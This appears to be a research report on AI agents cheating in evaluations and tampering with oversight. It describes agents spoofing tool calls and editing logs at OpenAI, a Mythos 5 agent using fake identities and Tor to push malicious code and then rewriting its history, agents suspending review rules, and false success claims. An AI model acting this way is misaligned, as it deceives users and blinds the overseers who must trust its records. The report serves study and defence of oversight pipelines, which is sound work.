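The last rate is high enough to distort a comparison between models. If an agent appears to solve 24% of the tasks and 4.8% of its runs succeed by cheating, a fifth of its successes are false. However, CAISI's original instructions didn't tell agents they must use the specified flaw, so some may have thought the task allowed what they did. CAISI has since added the rule.

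CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. Five models edited test code on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the scorer restores the original tests before grading. The low rates in the table are therefore partly due to well-designed scorers, and the same models might succeed more often against weaker ones.

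CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much and removing the false alarms by hand. Reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solutions. CAISI also advises evaluators to keep agents away from the files that determine their scores, add tests the agents don't know about, state every rule they will enforce, and count rule-breaking solutions as failures.

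Evaluators should publish transcripts too. CAISI had been allowing internet access on SWE-bench Verified when it learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran the benchmark offline. It now runs coding tests offline and, in security tests, limits internet use to installing software and visiting approved sites. Agents may do worse under these limits than they would in real work, where they could look things up.

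### Why the UK's figures are a lower bound

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers security exercises in which an agent must find a hidden string of characters. Breaking into computers is part of these exercises, so AISI counted as cheating only actions that broke the rules or fell outside the task's scope. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions and attacking a system that wasn't the target.

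Every model in the study tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others, so AISI thinks training methods matter a great deal. CAISI's *Background* summarizes an earlier experiment with deliberately impossible tasks, in which more capable models generally cheated more. The results may differ because an agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating.

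A setup mistake made one of AISI's own tasks impossible. The agent kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI acknowledges that it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

AISI used an AI monitor to read the agents' reasoning and actions, and warns that the monitor may have missed some cases. If a monitor detects cheating in 12% of runs and catches 80% of all cases, the true rate is 15%, assuming no false alarms. But evaluators have to estimate the share of cases a monitor catches. AISI tested its monitor on cheating that people had already identified, which excludes any kind that people miss too, so the true rate could be higher even after this correction.

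When asked, the models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was allowed, which may have been an honest misunderstanding. Their chains of thought often didn't mention the cheating either, although in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

Cheating can make a measurement unreliable even when evaluators detect it. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software, and the estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which it detected cheating.

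| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. An agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

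### Forty-four documented incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR rated each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. 25 cases involved both. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from transcripts or other logs. METR therefore concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident, as long as someone applied it.

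These numbers don't show how common such incidents are. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in its own evaluations and selected the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting. Companies supplied 2 more anonymously. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. That imbalance probably reflects what each company publishes more than how its models behave. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

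The survey leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, but such tests can show what an agent does when it disagrees with its instructions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) simulated a research project that the agent was likely to object to on ethical grounds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the work and presented it as legitimate in 11 of 20 runs. One other model made a covert change in 1 of 20 runs, and the remaining ten made none in 200 runs combined. Several of those ten often made unauthorized changes but told the team.

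In the researchers' main example, Gemini first reported a successful run, then admitted the change after the simulated project leader asked whether the run had used the approved materials and whether the summary had left anything out. A specific question is harder to answer misleadingly than a general request for a report, although one conversation can't show how often asking one gets an honest answer.

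Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that produced failures and refined this one partly on Gemini, so the results don't rank the models fairly. Twenty runs are also too few to rule out occasional covert changes by a model.

METR also studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The agents' usual motive seems to have been to finish the assignment, which is also what training rewards.

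### Overselling in real coding sessions

A collection of incidents can't show how often they happen in ordinary work. In 2026, researchers estimated this from 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset named SWE-chat and others from their own use of coding agents. They looked for two behaviors:

- Overselling means that an agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the transcript supports.
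- Monitor evasion means that an agent weakens the monitoring or review of its work without the user's permission. It counts even if the agent openly says what it did.

The researchers called a case severe if it had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into use, or if the misconduct was flagrant. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

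In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned product. The tool for asking questions was faulty and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user noticed and asked where the answers had come from. The transcript had recorded every empty answer, so anyone who compared it with the file could have found the problem.

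In another session, a project's rules required a review before new code could be added to the main version. The agent suspended the requirement, added its own code, and then restored it. Because the suspension was a passing state, anyone who checked the settings afterward would have found the rule in force. The transcript showed the change because it recorded the agent's actions in order.

Many agents that evaded review called doing so "pragmatic" or said their changes were too minor to check. Some claimed that failing tests were unrelated to their work but seldom confirmed this. This reasoning looks more like impatience than a plan to deceive, but the code still went unreviewed.

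An AI judge applied the definitions. A second model then argued against each severe finding, and the researchers reviewed disagreements. They prioritized avoiding false accusations of severe misconduct, so they probably missed some real cases. Omissions were the hardest to detect, because a judge has to read the whole transcript to confirm that a required step never happened.

The results don't support comparisons between models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Suppose two models each evade 4% of the reviews they encounter. If 75% of the first model's sessions include a review and only 25% of the second's do, evasion will appear in 3% of the first model's sessions and 1% of the second's. Similarly, one user's sessions in the actual data contained almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user had set explicit review rules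 that agents could break. A fair comparison would give every model the same tasks.

### What a screenshot leaves out

Some agents operate a computer through its graphical interface by clicking and typing. Judges of their work often rely on screenshots and the agent's own account. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes how both can mislead. An agent may report that it filled in a spreadsheet cell when it edited a different one. Or it may type the correct formula but close the window before saving the file, so each screenshot looks right but the saved spreadsheet is wrong.

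Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents falsely claim success. In 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, software checked whether the agent had made the correct changes. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and claimed success in 616 of those, or 36%. If they also claimed success every time they succeeded, about 7% of their claims of success were false.

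False claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. An independent check may discourage false claims, although Advani cautions that establishing the cause would require more settings of this kind.

AI judges were poor at recognizing false claims. Five models, each tested with several sets of instructions, never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, even with the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. It is useful as a first filter, but it depends on how current agents write.

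Checking the final state is usually better. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two kinds of automatic verdict with human judgments of 120 tasks. Verdicts from programs that read the applications' data matched the human judgments on 113 tasks, while verdicts from an AI judge that relied on screenshots matched on 95.

Those programs were carefully designed, but a program that looks for the result in the wrong place can be as unreliable as a screenshot. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested a system that inspects the application before deciding what to check. The table gives each method's false-positive rate, which is the share of failed runs it accepted as successes.

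| Test environment | AI judge of screenshots | Automatically written checks | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% |

On OSWorld, almost a third of the runs that the screenshot judge accepted had failed. VeriCUA made fewer such mistakes, partly because it could decline to give a verdict. It declined on 18% of AndroidWorld runs and 22% of OSWorld runs, which a person would have to check.

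State checks can also reject good work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reexamined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these the agent had succeeded, and in the other 7 the task was broken. OSWorld's checks of the final state wrongly rejected 8 of 57 runs because agents had found valid solutions that the checks didn't allow for. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how often the benchmarks accepted bad work.

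In *WindowsWorld* (2026), an AI judge agreed closely with human annotators overall, but it sometimes accepted a failed run because another window covered the real state, or rejected a successful one because the correct state had appeared only briefly. More frequent screenshots would help with the second problem, but not with changes that never appear on the screen, such as the deletion of a database entry, which *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists among the reasons that judges miss successes.

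Newer judges can look for evidence themselves. *AgentHorizon* (2026) distinguishes judges that receive a fixed account of a run from those that can use tools to retrieve any part of it. One of the two judges in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* also has read-only access to the machine's files and databases, so it would detect the unsaved spreadsheet.

Human verdicts are an imperfect standard for all of these comparisons. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 runs that other people had labeled successful and rejected 8 of them. In one rejected run, the agent had to find a picture of a desktop screenshot but chose a screenshot from a phone.

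A correct final state doesn't prove that the agent followed the rules. The coding agent that suspended a review requirement restored the setting afterward. For tasks like this, an observer needs both the final state and a record of how the agent reached it.

### Poor concealment or poor detection?

METR's survey contains no case of an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing a log. Current agents may be poor at concealing their actions, or the survey may include only poorly concealed actions because nobody could report the well-concealed ones.

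The number of known incidents can't show how many skilled attempts at concealment there were. Suppose investigators find half of 90 crude attempts and none of the skilled ones. They will list 45 cases whether there were 10 skilled attempts or 900.

In early 2026, METR found that agents were significantly weaker at work that required stealth or understanding an adversary than at engineering tasks with results that are easy to check. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have discovered the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that the most advanced models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did, because they needed written reasoning for hard tasks.

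That conclusion applies best to concealment that takes planning. METR's 2025 experiments similarly found that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, a monitor could almost always detect this from the text. But leaving a failed test out of a summary takes no planning, and AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was fairly overt, and OpenAI had found and reported several incidents itself, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. METR considered the overtness and OpenAI's reporting reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies. The inference is limited, since a company that catches obvious misconduct may still miss well-hidden misconduct. METR also warned that it could become more concerned if future models showed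 far fewer problems, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

Companies can reduce this uncertainty by planting known examples of concealment and measuring how many their monitors catch. Suppose the number of detected incidents falls from 40 to 10. If the monitors catch 80% of the planted examples both times, the true number has probably fallen from about 50 to 12 or 13. If they now catch only 20%, the true number is probably still about 50. This method is limited because people can plant only the kinds of concealment they have thought of.

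For the agents of early 2026, poor concealment is the more plausible explanation, because METR measured their stealth abilities separately from the incidents and found them weak. That evidence becomes weaker as models become more capable, and in July 2026 agents at OpenAI falsified some of their own tool records.

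## Agents that altered their own records: the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI falsified parts of their own transcripts during a test of their hacking skills, trying to get past a check that OpenAI wasn't running. Later that month, an agent that AISI was testing edited its earlier public activity after an outsider accused it of spreading malware. Investigators reconstructed both incidents largely from the agents' transcripts, so gaps and false entries in those transcripts limit what anyone can conclude.

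### The attack on Hugging Face

The ExploitGym benchmark measures whether an agent can use a known flaw in a program to break into it. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, with some of its usual safeguards turned off to measure the models' full abilities.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how OpenAI scored the tasks. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

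According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI found evidence of its own agents' involvement on July 20, a day after an alert about unusual activity inside its research systems.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them transcripts, interviews with researchers and free use of its models, worth about $400,000. METR took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked in the text.

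### A check that OpenAI wasn't running

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that the specified flaw cannot be exploited in 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

The agents soon worked out the correct flags without breaking into the programs. They could have submitted these for full marks. But their instructions warned that they would fail if they used any flaw other than the specified one, and they had read the paper describing ExploitGym. They concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. An agent whose transcript already showed a flag from the wrong source considered itself "poisoned".

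OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents put a great deal of work into deceiving a scorer that didn't exist. Lang and colleagues' theory explains how training can reward concealment when an evaluator sees only part of what happened. At OpenAI, a mistaken belief about what the evaluator would see was enough to make agents try to conceal things, whatever their training had rewarded.

Agents don't always behave better when they believe someone will read the transcript. In the small test of o3, a threat of disqualification reduced cheating, but those tasks had honest solutions. An agent with an impossible task can't pass honestly, so warning it that the transcript will be checked may give it a reason to falsify the transcript.

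### What the investigators found in the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, all of which included the agents' chains of thought. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. That figure comes from an AI classifier that seems to have applied the investigators' instructions narrowly. Earlier, looser searches that also counted some other kinds of interference with scoring gave about 50%.

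At least 96 transcripts, or just over 7%, contained spoofed tool calls, meaning that some of the displayed calls or outputs were not the real ones. The true number is probably higher, because the classifier missed several cases that the investigators knew about, including one involving the agent that had started the main message board. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognize. They found no agent that had spoofed many calls to achieve some further goal.

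The agents had less success changing existing entries. Some edited or deleted log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts that the investigators received, which a separate mechanism had produced. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry in the real transcript.

Storing the transcript where the agents couldn't access it protected old entries but, like a hash chain, didn't guarantee that new ones were true.

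### Three visits and a late discovery

The investigators didn't discover the spoofing until their third visit to OpenAI.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated coverage | Spoofed tool calls found |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Not yet measured | None |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | About 30% of activity related to the attack | None |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% of message-board activity | In at least 96 transcripts |

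OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. On August 3 the investigators proposed a broader selection, but OpenAI said it would take substantial extra time to assemble. After further checks showed how much was missing, OpenAI used a simple text search to find agents that had used the message board, and supplied those transcripts. An account published after the second visit would not have mentioned spoofed tool calls.

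The investigators were limited by how they searched as well as by the smaller set of transcripts. On the first visit, they searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for deception. If 7.4% of transcripts contain spoofing, a random sample of 10 has a 46% chance of including none, and a sample of 30 has a 10% chance. On the second visit, they searched all 285, which would contain about 21 affected transcripts at the same rate, but they were looking for attempts to deceive people. They noticed the spoofing on the third visit, while following up an earlier search, and only then searched specifically for transcript tampering.

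Auditors who ask a monitor to look for "deception" could easily repeat this mistake, because a model may not classify an experiment with a tool's output as deceptive, particularly if there is no apparent victim.

### Missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. Tool outputs sometimes included the current time, and the investigators spaced the other actions evenly between these known times. If the output showed 10:00 at an agent's 100th action and 10:30 at its 160th, the estimate for the 120th would be 10:10.

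To test the method, they hid one known time and estimated it from its neighbors. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together and the method works best there. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

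Timing errors of a few minutes hardly affect an outline of events that lasted several days, but they can reverse the order of two actions and make the wrong agent appear to have had an idea first. One apparent case of tampering seemed to have happened before the main message board existed. The investigators suspect that its estimated time was wrong, that the transcript was out of order, or that the incident wasn't tampering.

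### Activity lost in resets

Sometimes an agent's container (its isolated computing environment) returned to an earlier state. This reset erased the latest part of the agent's transcript and its memory of that period, but the messages it had already sent to other agents remained. One agent later found messages it had sent and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. Some transcripts also ended too early. To measure how much was missing overall, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had written each one. They found the action for 93, identified the likely author of six more, and couldn't trace the last. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of message-board activity. With a sample of 100, the true share could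 plausibly be from 86% to 97%.

This check was possible because the messages and transcripts were separate records of the same events. However, it measures only activity that produced a message, so it would not detect hours of work missing from a transcript if the agent never mentioned that work.

The missing parts may also matter more than their size suggests. A false record would be most useful to an agent when it submitted its answer, normally at the end of a run, and some of the missing parts were endings. Many of the most active agents also stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Wijk and colleagues didn't closely examine how agents cheated when they submitted. Their finding that the spoofing was experimental is therefore better supported for the middle of the runs than for the end.

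### Who wrote the messages, and whether anyone changed them

The message board had no way to confirm who had written a message, so any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys, and 429 of the board's roughly 63,000 messages were signed. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

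The investigators couldn't rely on names alone either. With the larger set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it and found that most names referred to one agent throughout.

Wijk and colleagues were less certain that the messages themselves were intact. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. The researchers think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any way that mattered. They saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed, and the agents had little reason to change them. However, the researchers had no transcripts from the days just before OpenAI copied the board, when the agents had the most control.

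### Analysis by a model that had taken part

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of 2 million tokens contains roughly 1.5 million words, which would take about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 65 years of full-time work to read.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check properly. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

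GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had given a harmful change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description. The first analysis didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the reviewing agent suggested that the first analysis may have made the behavior sound too serious, because other agents had approved it.

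Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed. They also worried that reading about so much cooperation between agents might make the model more inclined to cover for those agents. The research model responsible for most of the attack wasn't available, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it after the incident.

This dependence weakens some findings more than others. A person can check the transcript of any spoofed call the model reports, so the 96 cases don't rest entirely on the model's judgment, but there is nothing comparable to check when the model reports that it found nothing. A model biased in favor of the agents would therefore make the count too low, and would most weaken the finding that no larger falsification occurred.

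### Could a larger falsification have gone unnoticed?

Wijk and colleagues think large-scale tampering was unlikely to have happened without their knowledge. The simple tests they saw were far less sophisticated than tampering that removes every trace of itself. If agents had tried to progress from one to the other, the investigators would have expected to find attempts of intermediate quality. They found none, and they saw no messages in which agents announced that they had succeeded, though they didn't search the messages thoroughly.

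Two other observations support their view. The spoofing they found required preparations that were visible in the transcript, so even an agent that falsified later entries left a sign that something was wrong. At least a dozen agents also developed the methods together, and nearly a hundred repeated the results. Since they shared their progress so freely, they would probably have shared a much better method if one of them had found it.

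The argument from intermediate cases is stronger against many hidden falsifications than against a few. If there were 20 moderately subtle cases and the searches had a 20% chance of detecting each one, they would miss all of them only about 1% of the time. With three such cases, they would miss all of them about half the time.

Wijk and colleagues couldn't fully rule out undetected tampering, because fully successful tampering would leave no trace in the transcript. Their searches had missed even some simple cases, and records of some of the agents' activity were missing. An agent that had erased its own history might look the same as one that had undergone an ordinary reset. The agents also gained further access to OpenAI's systems between July 13 and July 19, outside the period OpenAI had set for the investigation. That access might have let them change older records.

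### Reasoning that the agents left alone

The agents tried to falsify their actions and the results, but they discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought, where a scorer with the full transcript could have read them. One agent wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" A search for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer found none.

Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. OpenAI tries to avoid training models on the content of their reasoning, so the agents may have learned that scorers don't look at it. They may also have got this impression from the ExploitGym paper. Either way, the investigators could tell from the reasoning why agents were altering outputs. Future investigators may not have this advantage, since strong training pressure on the chain of thought can lead models to hide their cheating.

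In every case the investigators saw, an agent that wrote about altering its transcript wanted to fool the automated scorer. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding things from people. The clearest exceptions targeted outsiders, such as the harmless-sounding description attached to the harmful change at Hugging Face. OpenAI likewise reported little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

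This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives, but less so about the reliability of the evidence, because a person who reads a false output is misled even if the agent meant it for a program. OpenAI also could not rely on the agents to report the problem. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person to the cheating or the attack, and none did.

### OpenAI's statement about its logs

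OpenAI and the investigators both published their reports on August 26, and they appear to disagree about the records. OpenAI acknowledged that models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs. But it wrote that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

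They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI had read and commented on their drafts, including one they submitted after finding the spoofed calls. So OpenAI probably knew about the finding when it published its statement.

Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received. This is easy to believe of the graders. In this test, OpenAI didn't have a model read the transcripts to check how agents had obtained their flags, so there was no such check for altered outputs to mislead. The statement would then be correct, but it wouldn't show how well a grader that read transcripts would have handled altered outputs.

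It is less clear whether the monitors also received altered outputs. OpenAI had mainly monitored chains of thought from employees' use of coding agents, not from research tests like this one, although it has since expanded the monitoring. Perhaps no such monitor read these transcripts during the incident. But OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that they were later running monitors over the transcripts they believed were involved. If those were the same files the investigators had, the monitors received altered outputs too.

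OpenAI may also have been referring only to attempts to change entries after the software had stored them. None of those is known to have succeeded, so its sentence would then agree with the investigators' findings. The sentence also follows a discussion of cheating during training, so it may partly describe other runs. Neither reading is obvious from the wording, which covers attempts to manipulate records of tool use in general.

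To settle the question, OpenAI would have to identify the record its monitors read and compare it with the 96 transcripts at the points where the investigators found spoofing. If the monitors' record shows the real calls and outputs there, both statements are true. If it shows the same false calls and outputs, OpenAI's statement is wrong in its ordinary sense. The comparison wouldn't require knowing what the agents intended.

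Finding out what ran at those points would require a separate record that the agents couldn't alter. Neither report identifies one that covers every tool call.

The public evidence supports the investigators' finding better than OpenAI's claim. The investigators gave a count, described examples and explained how they had searched, while OpenAI gave one sentence and didn't say which logs it meant. Wijk and colleagues also guessed that if OpenAI had used a model to check how agents obtained their flags, that model would have read transcripts like theirs. But outsiders can't check either claim because they don't have the transcripts.

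### The UK institute's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that altered a different kind of record during a test. Agents in the test had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure what the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

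In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code.

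When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that the agent also denied the code was harmful and used a second account to claim to have reviewed the code and found no malware. The agent then thanked that account for its independent verification. The maintainer still refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from the incident.

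Unlike the agents at OpenAI, this one was trying to deceive people. It changed its public activity but not AISI's record of its run, so anyone who first looked at the project after the edits would have seen a more innocent version of events. AISI's staff could compare that version with the agent's transcript, and they reviewed the full set of runs with automated scans and by hand.

AISI discovered this through its security monitoring, not by reading transcripts as the test ran. On July 28, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

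The alert worked because it came from network monitoring outside the agent's control, so the agent couldn't hide its traffic from AISI by editing a page on GitHub. But the monitoring was a general security measure that depended on unusual network activity. If the agent had used only ordinary connections to GitHub, AISI might have noticed much later. The unauthorized activity had already begun on July 25, three days before the alert. AISI acknowledged that monitoring designed to follow the test live could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner.

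Mythos 5 took unauthorized action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but that isn't a reliable rate because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so a single agent's persistence affected several runs.

AISI found mixed evidence about whether the agent understood that the people were real or believed they were part of the exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task, much like the impossible tasks at OpenAI. But agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently and was auditing its past tests for similar behavior it might have missed.

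## Defenses for the agent oversight pipeline, as of December 2026

The falsified tool calls at OpenAI were easy to recognize once investigators had found them. David Rein of METR makes a similar observation about the year's other incidents in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026). He writes that AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers and leave plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in logs. But he points out that this evidence is useful only if an agent can't interfere with the systems that collect it, so he proposes that developers treat everything an agent produces as untrusted input and the systems that record and display it as security-critical.

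An agent's text passes through logging software, a viewer and often an AI monitor, all of which should treat it as untrusted input, meaning data that someone may have written to mislead or take over the program that reads it. Websites treat whatever visitors type into a form the same way. As one precaution, the recorder can store each piece of text with its source and length. If an entry states that the next 4,200 bytes are a tool's output, the software that reads the log will treat all of them as output, even if some look like the start of another entry.

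AI monitors are harder to protect, because a language model receives its instructions and the evidence as the same kind of text. Developers can lower the risk, but not remove it, by clearly marking the boundary between the two and testing the monitor on transcripts that contain remarks addressed to it.

If recorders and viewers are security-critical, they should be as tamper-proof, unavoidable and testable as Anderson's 1972 reference monitor. By that standard, a viewer that occasionally drops a line has a security flaw even if no agent has exploited it.

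### Recording outside the agent's reach

The executor should record tool calls, since every call passes through it. It should run outside the sandbox that holds the agent's commands, so that the agent can't edit old entries. It should write each entry from the request it carried out and the bytes it received, never from the agent's description, so that the agent can't add calls that never happened.

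But the output still comes from inside the sandbox. If a script prints that 400 tests passed, the executor correctly records that output, but it can't verify whether any tests ran.

A company that relies on a supplier's transcripts may also miss some activity. Anthropic's Compliance API gives companies access to transcripts of Claude Code sessions, but according to The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026), it doesn't cover activity with other developers' models, local configurations or local hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points in a session).

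Recording an agent's activity independently of the agent can fill some of these gaps. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that monitors an agent's connection to the language model and its use of the operating system's kernel, neither of which the agent can avoid. The tool uses eBPF, a facility that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. Some read the decrypted messages between the agent and the model, and others record events such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a network.

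AgentSight then has to work out which events resulted from which of the model's replies. It uses three clues:

- The program responsible descends from the agent's own process.
- The event happened within a short window after the reply, set at 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- The reply and the event mention the same file, address or command.

The clues make up for one another's weaknesses. Timing alone would link the agent to a scheduled backup that starts 200 milliseconds after a reply, but process ancestry shows that the backup didn't come from the agent. Ancestry also links the agent to a software build that is still writing files ten minutes later, far outside the time window. A second AI model reads the linked events and explains any that look suspicious.

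Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown with Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average slowdown is 2.9%, similar to the lower figures for the audit systems of 2020 to 2024. Three runs are too few to measure a difference of about a second precisely, because an agent's speed also depends on how quickly the model replies. But the true slowdown is probably small enough for most uses.

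In one demonstration, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server while it built a program. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. An ordinary transcript might have shown only a script that ran successfully. This was a single staged attack, so it shows that the monitoring method can work but not how often it would.

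If the agent can become an administrator, it may be able to tamper with these observation points, since the recorder runs on the same machine. Zheng and colleagues' term "tamper-proof" is too strong in that case. An operator can reduce the risk by running the agent in a virtual machine and recording from outside it, or by immediately sending entries to another computer.

AgentSight also saves space by keeping only events from the agent and its descendant processes. This leaves out changes that an already running service, such as a database, makes at the agent's request, so the operator needs to log such services separately. The tests measured speed but not lost events, so an operator should check for those too, as with older audit tools.

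Network monitoring can take place even farther from the agent, and it is how AISI discovered its July incident. If the traffic is encrypted, a monitor can usually see where data went and how much, but not what it contained. Monitoring is more useful when the agent's connections are restricted. If an agent needs only 12 addresses, any attempt to reach another deserves attention, whereas with open internet access the same attempt would be hard to notice among thousands of ordinary connections.

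### Tool records that survive a reset

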